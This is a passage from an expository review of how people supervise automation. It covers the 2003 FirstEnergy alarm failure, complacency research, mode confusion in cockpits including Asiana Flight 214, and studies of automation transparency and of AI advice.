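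A similar lapse had disabled a second safeguard. The regional coordinator, MISO, had software that estimated the state of the network every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic schedule to correct a problem, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. No one noticed for more than an hour and a half, and a further data problem kept the software from working fully again until 16:04.

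The earlier alarm calculation helps to explain why people trust a quiet screen. While the alarm works, the chance of a failure during a silent check is about one in a million. If the alarm has stopped working, the chance is still only one in 10,000, but that is a hundred times higher, and the screen looks the same. False alarms are useful here because they show that the alarm still works. A working alarm of that kind would stay silent for 500 checks in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, so a long silence ought to arouse suspicion. A better alarm, which hardly ever sounds falsely, would often stay silent that long even when working, so a long silence would not show that it had failed.

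### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Calling the FirstEnergy operators complacent does not explain why they missed the failure. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that this kind of explanation is circular. An investigator concludes that operators were complacent because they missed the failure, and then explains that they missed it because they were complacent. The label also draws attention away from things that a company can change, which at FirstEnergy included a pager system that alerted the wrong people and an alarm program that had failed before. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the industry's reliability council, NERC, likewise refused to accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and looked for causes in the decisions of people and organisations.

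Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a different objection, that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Checking takes time away from other work, so a sensible operator checks reliable equipment rarely and will sometimes miss a failure. To prove complacency, one would have to show that the operator checked less often than was best.

A simple model shows how rare the best rate can be. Suppose that each check costs c, that failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and that an undetected failure costs d per hour. If the operator checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

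c/T + λdT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2c/λd). Let a check cost 1 and an undetected failure 50 per hour. If the machine fails once in 100 hours, the operator should check every 2 hours. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, every 20 hours is best, and on average a failure will go unnoticed for 10 hours. (The figures are invented, and the model assumes that damage grows steadily. For a failure that does all its damage within minutes, occasional checks are of little use at any interval.)

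Parasuraman and Manzey reply to both objections in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They accept that a missed failure is not enough to show complacency, and say researchers should also measure how often people look at the relevant information, for example by tracking their eyes, and compare this with some standard. They describe complacency as people shifting their attention away from the automated task when other tasks compete for it, and they report it in experts as well as novices.

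This answers the charge of circularity in studies that measured where people looked. It answers Moray and Inagaki's objection less completely, because outside a laboratory hardly anyone knows the best rate of checking. Even so, a rational choice to check less is an unlikely explanation for some of the 1993 results. Participants whose automation missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions had good reason to keep checking it, yet they caught few of the misses. Accident investigations seldom have a record of where people looked, so Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies fully to them.

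### What helps

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. Telling people to be careful is nevertheless the most common remedy. Adding a colleague may not prevent the bias either, since it can affect teams as well as individuals. Letting people experience a failure is more promising, because a failure changes how they use an aid more than a run of correct results does. A simulator can provide that experience safely.

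Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. This is more practical than varying the automation's reliability, which the 1993 experiment suggests, because no sensible operator would make an autopilot worse so that pilots watch it more closely. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the benefit of handing back control as well established, and presents a computer model that reproduces both this benefit and the basic complacency effect. The model was built to explain known findings, so it adds little evidence of its own. Handing back control requires a moment when a human mistake would be harmless, and it gives up some of the automation's benefit.

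Airport security software tests screeners by inserting a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag. If the screener flags it, the software shows that it was a test. If not, it records a miss. Airports do this because people overlook rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

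Planted cases make targets less rare and also measure performance. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 contains a real weapon and the software plants an image in one bag in 50. A screener who examines 10,000 bags will see about 200 test images, enough to estimate a detection rate of 90 per cent to within about 4 points either way. To learn as much from real weapons, the airport would need about two million bags. Because real weapons are so rare, it is much harder to establish that the tests improve their detection. The tests also cover only the threats that someone thought to include, and they are suitable only where a false case can be withdrawn before anyone acts on it. A planted fault on a live power network, for example, could lead an operator to disconnect a healthy line.

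Rotation and rest reduce the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that people kept up their performance better with shorter watches, breaks and feedback. A fresh observer may also notice what others have stopped seeing. At FirstEnergy, a technician arriving for the 15:00 shift noticed that a remote terminal was dead and telephoned the control room at 14:36. But a rested person can rely on an aid as heavily as a tired one, and each change of shift brings in someone who doesn't yet know what the plant is doing. Rotation therefore suits baggage screening better than running a refinery.

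None of these measures would reliably reveal that an alarm has failed. Engineers detect such failures with a watchdog, a separate device that sounds when the alarm program stops sending a regular signal. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that an alarm system can be set up to warn of its own failure, and that FirstEnergy's was not.

The watchdog has to test whether alarms reach the operators. When the computer staff restarted the server at 15:08, the diagnostics showed every expected process running, although the alarms were still frozen. A regular signal from a running program could have been just as misleading. A safer test feeds in a false fault, labelled so that nobody acts on it, and checks that an alarm appears on the operators' screens. If none appears, the watchdog must warn both the control room and the computer staff, through equipment that does not depend on the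 failed system.

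## Automation surprise and mode confusion

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected. The automation may be working as designed, in which case a watchdog that can detect a stopped alarm program does not help. The user has to work out what the machine is doing before choosing how to correct it, often with little time left.

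### The pilots' questions

In the 1980s, airlines began flying aircraft with a flight management system, a computer that can follow a programmed route and control height and speed. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami surveyed pilots of these aircraft for NASA. He wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the equipment was highly reliable but created opportunities for new and more serious kinds of human error. Even experienced pilots told him they found themselves asking "What is it doing now?", "Why is it doing that?" and "What is it going to do next?"

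In Wiener's 1989 survey of almost 300 Boeing 757 pilots, about 55 per cent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 30 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand (reported in Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, 1998). When Nadine Sarter and David Woods repeated the survey with Airbus A320 pilots, the figures were 67 and 40 per cent. These results do not show how often each pilot was surprised or whether the surprises did any harm.

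Much of the difficulty came from modes. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input or situation. For example, an autopilot in vertical-speed mode climbs at a chosen rate, while in airspeed mode it holds a chosen speed and climbs at whatever rate that allows. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does.

Early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which reacted only to their users' commands. As Sarter and Woods (1993) point out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a flight management system can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or nears an unsafe condition. The system offers pilots at least five ways to change altitude, and they have to know how each works, choose between them, and keep track of which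 is active.

### When surprises are likely

Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings drew this research together in a 1997 chapter called "Automation Surprises". A year later, Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, named three conditions that make a surprise most likely when they occur together:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding command from its user.
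- The user's mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Weak feedback also helps the gaps persist, because a pilot who cannot see why the automation did something learns little from watching it.

Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover the mismatch when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the height where it should have levelled off. They seldom discover it from the displays that show what the automation is doing. A mode display may change by only a few letters, and a pilot who does not know that a change is possible has no reason to look for one. Pilots check height and speed anyway, but a new mode takes time to affect them, and this delay leaves the crew less time to recover.

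Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a confidential reporting system for airline events from 2012 and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the pilots. In 149 of these (64 per cent), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. When the aircraft left its course, air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots in 63 per cent of cases. Both proportions are probably higher than in ordinary flying, because pilots gain some protection from penalties by reporting a deviation and have less reason to report a surprise they corrected at once.

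Trippe and Mauro identified what led to the surprise in 213 of the reports. In 140 of them, the pilots had made an error operating the automation, such as entering a route change wrongly. In 73 of those 140, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in about a fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers ask for many changes and the crew is busy preparing to land.

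Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn about the automation was when to switch it off. The 2012 reports suggest that crews often do not need to, since in 110 of the roughly 200 cases with enough detail, they recovered with at least some of the automation still flying the aircraft.

### A simulator study of airline pilots

Surveys and incident reports depend on what pilots remember and choose to tell, so Sarter and Woods observed 20 airline pilots directly in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Each pilot flew the same 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer recorded what the pilot did and said.

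The researchers had built the flight around weaknesses they knew of from an earlier survey and from watching training sessions. They also asked the pilots questions, mostly during quiet parts of the flight. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. At least 14 showed deficiencies in each of these seven tasks:

| Task | Result |
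|---|---|
| Stop a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 pilots mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle without a prompt |
| Predict the mode displays during the take-off run | 5 named both of the important ones |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the height |
| Leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
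| Explain how the automation controls speed in two types of programmed descent | 9 knew for one type, 8 for the other |
| Say where each type of descent ends | 12 knew for one type, 9 for the other |
| Say what happens if the radio beam for the descent fails | 54 per cent knew for a failure above 1,500 feet, 15 per cent for one below |

The researchers apparently counted partly correct answers as deficiencies, which would explain how 12 pilots could know half of the answer about where descents end.

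A pilot who aborts a take-off needs to know whether the autothrottle is still controlling the thrust levers. When a take-off begins, the autothrottle moves the levers forward to take-off power. Once the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle stops moving them, and the pilot can move them by hand. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it will push them forward again.

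Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would stop the aircraft at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull the levers back, reverse the thrust and brake. When asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised they had forgotten to mention disconnecting it. Two pilots were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Of the four who had mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle without being prompted, one thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

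Some pilots knew the sequence of modes during take-off but did not use it to answer the question. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, and they recommend teaching facts about the automation in the situations where pilots will need them.

The pilots only described the procedure. In a real take-off, a pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them move, and some participants argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who did not expect the movement would be ready to resist it. The experiment is good evidence that most of these pilots did not understand the autothrottle at low speed, but weaker evidence that they would have mishandled the emergency.

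The pilots did have to deal with another failure in flight. During the final descent, the experimenters switched off the radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway, and several symbols vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not measure the delays precisely. The result resembles what happened in the FirstEnergy control room, where the only sign of the failure was also that something stopped appearing.

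Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed substantially on only three tasks, none among the seven in the table. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years with a few methods they know well, so they may never discover what they do not understand.

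Twenty volunteers on one type of aircraft are too few for precise percentages, but a larger study later found similar gaps. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to each explain three of five events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew. They analysed 178 of the questionnaires.

Pilots found it easiest to explain why an autopilot overshot the runway's radio beam when the turn towards it was too sharp. Eighty-three per cent gave only acceptable explanations, probably because a person flying by hand could overshoot in the same way. The figure was 49 per cent for an aircraft that kept climbing after the crew had selected a lower altitude, and 21 per cent for one that missed the height limits on a programmed descent. During such a descent, pilots cannot see the computer's calculations and cannot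 compare the event to flying by hand.

Captains averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft, and first officers about 2,000. Captains also rated the flight management system as easier to understand, but they explained the events no better than first officers did.

### Searching a design for disagreements

A simulator study can cover only a small fraction of the situations a crew may meet. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, and separately John Rushby, developed ways to search the design itself for mode confusion. The analyst lists the machine's possible states and the events that move it from one to another (a state machine). The analyst then describes the user's beliefs in the same way, applies the same events to both descriptions, and looks for a state in which they disagree.

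An imaginary car has three modes. In Off, the driver does everything. In Cruise, the car controls its speed. In Lane, it also steers. The driver knows how the buttons and the brake work, but doesn't know that the car stops steering when its camera loses the lane markings.

| Event | What the car does | What the driver believes it does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses "set" | Off → Cruise | The same |
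| Driver presses the lane button | Cruise → Lane, or Lane → Cruise | The same |
| Driver brakes | Any mode → Off | The same |
| Camera loses the lane markings | Lane → Cruise | Stays in Lane |

Each pair gives the car's mode first and the driver's belief about it second. The search starts at (Off, Off). Pressing "set" leads to (Cruise, Cruise), and pressing the lane button then leads to (Lane, Lane). If the lane markings then disappear, the state becomes (Cruise, Lane), and the driver thinks the car is steering when neither of them is.

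From there, suppose the driver presses the lane button to switch the steering off. The car switches it on instead, and the pair becomes (Lane, Cruise). With three modes there are nine conceivable pairs. The search reaches five, and in two of those the driver is wrong about the car's mode. The designer could remove both by adding a chime that sounds when the car stops steering, provided the driver hears and understands it.

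Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied the method to a surprise that had occurred in a NASA simulator study. An airline crew was climbing to 5,000 feet in a simulated MD-88. The captain had armed altitude capture, which tells the autopilot to level off at the selected height. Then four things happened in quick succession:

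1. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched the autopilot from vertical-speed mode to airspeed mode. Altitude capture remained armed.
2. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered a separate capture mode by itself, to level off smoothly. In doing so it disarmed altitude capture.
3. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of the capture mode. With altitude capture no longer armed, nothing would stop the climb.
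4. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

His explanation was wrong, because altitude capture had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that it had disarmed was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small window. Nobody could have noticed that in a tenth of a second and held back from turning the wheel. But the remaining 900 feet or so would have taken about 14 seconds at 4,000 feet per minute, and the window was blank throughout. The crew noticed the error from the altimeter, too late to avoid overshooting.

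Rushby assumed that a pilot has a simple and reasonable belief: once armed, altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected height or the pilot disarms it. The machine and the pilot then agree as long as

pilot believes capture is set = (altitude capture is armed) or (autopilot is in capture mode)

where each side is either true or false. A computer program tried every possible sequence of events and in about a quarter of a second found one that broke the rule. The pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft comes close to the selected height, and the pilot selects vertical speed, as in the simulator.

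Repairing the design was harder than finding the fault. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reached its target height. When Rushby put this change into his model, the search found a new surprise, in which altitude capture would disarm if the pilot selected the mode that holds the present height. He corrected that and found another. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would expect to cancel the manoeuvre, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the search found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states.

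The search is exhaustive only within the model. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and he acknowledged that the method leaves out problems such as too many demands on a pilot's attention. His account of what the pilot believes is also an assumption. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), extracting an accurate mental model from an operator remains difficult.

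Even so, the method avoids a weakness of mode confusion as an explanation for accidents. Confusion, like complacency, is easy to infer afterwards just because something went wrong. Searching the design finds the mismatch before anyone flies the aircraft and shows which sequence of events leads to it.

### Where pilots look

A mode display can correct a false belief only if the pilot reads it. In *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) describes an experiment in which Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots as each flew a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. At certain points the experimenters made the mode display show a false change to see whether the pilot would notice.

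In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens found that pilots looked at basic information, such as speed and height, much more than at the automation's mode displays. The pilots often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes that the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

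The pilots knew the experimenters were recording their eye movements, which probably made them check more carefully than usual. Looking more often might reveal some of the missed changes, but it would not help a pilot who reads a mode's name without knowing what the mode will do. Knowing how the modes work also helps pilots expect a change and check for it at the right time.

### Asiana Flight 214

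On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructs how the crew lost track of what was controlling the plane's speed.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, so they were approaching by eye. They were too high, so the pilot tried to descend faster by selecting flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The crew had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

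The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The pilot believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

At 500 feet, the aircraft had slowed to the correct 137 knots, but its engines were still idling and it kept slowing. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not begin to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

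The accident fits Woods and Sarter's three conditions fairly well. The pilot's action triggered the change to HOLD, but he had not asked for it. His mental model of what the autothrottle would do was wrong, and the only direct sign of the change was a word on the mode display.

The Safety Board's statement of the probable cause included poor management of the descent, poor monitoring of the airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing, as well as mode confusion. The contributing factors it named included fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

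A crew that watched its airspeed would have caught the problem even if it misunderstood the autothrottle, but pilots have less reason to check the speed when they think a machine is holding it.

A similar accident had happened at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods recount that the pilot of an Airbus A320 put the aircraft into open descent mode without realising it. In that mode the engines go to idle, and the automation ignores any height limits the crew has programmed. The aircraft crashed short of the runway. Pilots could activate open descent in at least three ways, one of which was to pull the speed knob without turning any altitude control.

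### How often surprises happen, and how serious they are

Research on accidents and in simulators concentrates on the worst cases. The best figures for ordinary flying come from Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts's survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, published in 2017. Each pilot experienced about three automation surprises a year on average. Fewer than one in ten of the surprises examined put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong height or speed, and serious consequences were rare.

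By this estimate, an airline's 1,000 pilots would recall about 3,000 surprises a year, of which up to 300 would involve an undesired state. The number of separate events would be lower, because two pilots on the same flight may both remember the same one. The pilots behind the estimate relied on memory and may have forgotten minor cases. The proportion of surprises involving an undesired state is far below the 64 per cent in the American incident reports, partly because pilots report the most serious events.

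In a 2013 report on how crews manage flight paths, a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots still had difficulty selecting, tracking and understanding autoflight modes. It also found that pilots frequently prevent problems from becoming dangerous, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

Woods and Sarter give two reasons why so few automation surprises end in accidents. Crews usually recover by using their expertise and the methods they have developed for working with awkward equipment. A surprise also usually becomes dangerous only when combined with other difficulties, such as fatigue, an unusual situation or poor coordination between the pilots. The Asiana crew faced several of these at once. A low accident rate is therefore evidence that skilled crews can handle confusing automation most of the time, but it is weaker evidence of how people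 with less training or time would manage.

Researchers disagree about what causes automation surprises. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two accounts. The first measures one person's thinking against a norm, and the second studies how people and machines jointly make sense of a situation. De Boer and Hurts side with the second in one respect, since they attribute surprises to the complexity of systems and interfaces more than to errors in pilots' thinking. The disagreement affects what an airline or manufacturer would try to change.

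Training pilots and changing their displays can both help. Feary and colleagues found that airline pilots in an MD-11 simulator performed better after training on the logic that controls climbs and descents, and better still when they also had a display that described what the aircraft was doing. But new crews have much else to learn, which limits the time for such training. Training managers complained to Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to teach than the time available, and that pilots learned only the basic modes in training and the rest while carrying passengers.

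## Transparency and what it achieves

Because training time is limited, designers have also tried to make automation easier to follow. In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), the psychologist Donald Norman blamed the poor feedback that people get from automation, not automation itself.

Norman asked readers to imagine two captains. One hands control to an autopilot and the other to a first officer, so neither is flying any longer. If the aircraft starts pulling to one side, the first officer has to turn the wheel further and further and will soon mention it. An autopilot makes the same correction silently. Something similar happened in 1985, when an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, and the crew did not realise how much it was correcting. After the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell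 about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

Norman thought designers provided so little feedback partly because the automation works without it. An autopilot flies just as well with no display. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* takes a similar view of modern flight decks and discusses how to make automation "an effective crewmember".

If Norman was right, people who can see what the automation is doing should be better at overriding it. Researchers have since tested this many times, with mixed results, partly because they have used "transparency" to mean several different things.

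### Four kinds of transparency

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. For engineers who build remotely operated robots, a transparent system is one the operator hardly notices. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing-through" transparency. Electronic stability control in cars is an example. It corrects a skid silently, and a driver would gain little from being told each step. This approach is safe only if people never have to step in, which Boeing wrongly assumed about the 737 MAX software.

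Research on overrides mostly studies "seeing-into" transparency, which shows people what the automation is doing, why, what it will do next and how uncertain its outputs are. Before using a system, people may also need to know how it is built and what it depends on. The table illustrates these kinds of information for an automatic controller that runs a pump to supply a machine with 100 litres of cooling water a minute.

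| What people can see | Example for the pump | Steps of an override it helps | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | Target flow, measured flow, pump speed, whether the controller is on | Noticing, and confirming that the machine has yielded | Operator |
| Reasons | The controller slowed the pump because the measured flow was above the target | Understanding | Maintainer, investigator, and an operator who has time |
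| Next actions and limits | The controller will hold the flow steady, but cannot do so if the supply pressure drops too far | Acting in time | Operator |
| Design and dependencies, before use | The controller relies on a single flow sensor, which needs recalibrating every year | Understanding, and carrying on without the automation | Maintainer, user, investigator |

A display that suits one person may be useless to another. An operator needs to see a few current values at a glance. An investigator arrives after the display has changed and needs a record of what the controller measured and did. Someone who buys a pump for a house may never look at its display, so the manual has to explain what will stop the pump working. Skraaning and colleagues describe a standards project by the engineering body IEEE that set out separate levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators,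 lawyers and the wider public.

Disclosure before use is the hardest kind to provide in full, because the manufacturer can list only the dependencies it knows about, and in a large network there may be no one who knows them all.

### Three levels and a drifting sensor

The best-known model of transparency comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, start from the usual division of situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and projecting. They propose three corresponding levels of information about an automated system:

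- Level 1 covers its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

Suppose that the pump's flow sensor begins to drift, and after ten weeks it reads 10 per cent too high. The controller has slowed the pump little by little to keep the reading at 100 litres a minute, so the true flow is 100/1.1, or about 91 litres. In a simple circuit, flow is roughly proportional to pump speed. A pump that used to run at 1,500 revolutions a minute would now run at about 1,364. (All the figures are invented.)

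At level 1, the operator sees a target of 100, a reading of 100 and a controller that is switched on. The only clue is the pump speed, which helps only someone who remembers that it used to be 1,500. At level 2, the display shows that the controller slowed the pump because the reading was above the target. This accurately describes what the controller did, but it makes a harmful action look sensible. At level 3, the display shows the controller's prediction that the flow will stay at 100. A display could provide all three levels and still reassure the operator, because all the information comes from the same faulty sensor.

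The operator needs something to compare the reading with. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing current data alongside past values and future expectations. If the display marked the speed the pump normally needs for 100 litres a minute, the operator would see a gap of 136 revolutions. The controller could also estimate the flow from the pump speed and warn that the estimate differs from the measured flow by 9 litres. This warning would fit level 3, which includes uncertainty, but the designer would have to think of it beforehand. A maintainer who knows that the controller relies on a single sensor would probably check that sensor first.

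Chen and colleagues do not claim that people always need all three levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. They also do not expect transparency to always increase trust. A good display should make people trust unreliable automation less.

The model has been influential, but Skraaning and colleagues concluded in 2020 that experiments had not validated it. The results were inconsistent, and researchers disagreed about what information belonged at each level, even within the laboratory that developed the model.

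### Evidence from people who supervise machines

The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 experimental papers that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. About half of the papers were military. The benefits of transparency depended on the participants' task.

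| Participants' task | Papers | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the automation's proposals | 6 | Three found better judgement of both good and bad proposals, and one found no effect. Workload did not change |
| Supervise the automation and step in | 5 | Mostly better performance and lower workload, with some exceptions |
| Only watch | 6 | Unclear, and few measured performance |

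Twelve of the 17 papers used participants who were not experts in the work, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasonably describe the overall trend as beneficial, but they could not calculate an average effect because the papers varied too much in their methods and reporting.

Only about five of these 17 papers tested transparency when the automation was wrong, and only one of those involved a machine that was already acting. In six papers, participants only watched and had nothing to override. Of the six on proposals, at least four measured how people dealt with bad ones. Of the five on supervision, only one clearly made people correct the automation itself, by putting a simple robot back on its track whenever it strayed. In that experiment, greater transparency increased workload and made no difference to awareness or performance.

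The most realistic evidence comes from the nuclear industry. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and protective devices. The more transparent version showed automatic activity next to each component on the screen, provided separate displays for detailed monitoring, and announced some of what the automation was doing.

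With this version, crews responded faster to minor and major disturbances, detected more deviations and achieved more of their goals. They also found the work less complex. In the second experiment, operators rated their own awareness higher when the spoken messages named the cause of a failure as well as the equipment. This suggests that giving the cause helps, although van de Merwe and colleagues note that such ratings may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

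In the third experiment, a program started up the whole plant from cold, and the crew monitored it and stepped in if it was interrupted. Two extra displays showed the current step, any alerts, the planned actions and what the program had already done. Crews with these displays did no better on awareness, workload or goals achieved. They also detected fewer deviations and checked less of the plant's information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch the plant and the program at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

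The third experiment differed from the others in both the kind of automation and how it was displayed, so it is unclear which difference removed the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to programs that carry out whole procedures. These programs resemble AI agents more closely than the automation in the first two experiments did.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment, in which 34 ships' navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload. Interpreting the system's information is closer to understanding a failure than to acting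 on it.

Two meta-analyses have estimated the benefit of transparency, and they disagree. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises the first, by Sargent and colleagues (2023), which covered both normal operation and automation failures. It found a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and that people relied more on transparent automation.

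Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, who wrote her doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto on the same subject, combined ten studies of task performance and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because the average of ten dissimilar studies is bound to be imprecise. According to the abstract of her talk to TorCHI, a Toronto group for human-computer interaction, different versions of the principle have led to contradictory results even in similar contexts. A designer therefore cannot assume that a new display will help just because others have.

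There is less evidence about disclosure before use. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions, with an aid whose advice on which way to turn was right 87.5 per cent of the time. They told the students beforehand that the aid considered the distance between the ships, the delay and the rules for passing other vessels. These students followed the advice more often, and steered more safely, than participants in an earlier study, who had followed their aid's advice 71 per cent of the time. But the earlier aid did not consider the passing rules, so better advice may explain part of the improvement. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation did not help.

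### Explanations and wrong advice

Greater reliance on automation is useful only when the automation is right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Participants received advice, sometimes with an explanation, from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice made people more accurate. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

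An explanation can make people accept more of an AI system's mistakes and still raise their average accuracy. In an invented example, a system is right 80 times in 100, and explanations raise acceptance by 5 percentage points for right and wrong advice alike. People then accept four more right answers and one more wrong one. Their average accuracy may go up although they have become worse at catching the system's mistakes, and an experimenter who reported only the average would miss this.

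*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports that participants accepted correct advice 94 per cent of the time with high transparency and 88 per cent with medium transparency. Transparency had no overall effect on how often they rejected wrong advice, which matters more for overriding faulty automation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), researchers failed to reproduce the benefits they had found in their own earlier studies. They could not rule out that this was because participants could also choose how much information to see.

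Another approach is to make people think before they accept the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who received advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. An employer would have to keep such a design against its users' wishes. The design also takes time to use, so it suits a doctor planning treatment better than a pilot near the ground.

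Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) meta-analysed 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when the people were better than the AI system, and to do worse when the system was better. Whether the system explained its advice made no significant difference.

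In most of these experiments, participants made single decisions and did not supervise a running machine. The experiments are good evidence that an explanation alone does not enable people to tell right advice from wrong. They provide little evidence about whether a clearer display would help an operator notice that a pump has slowed.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

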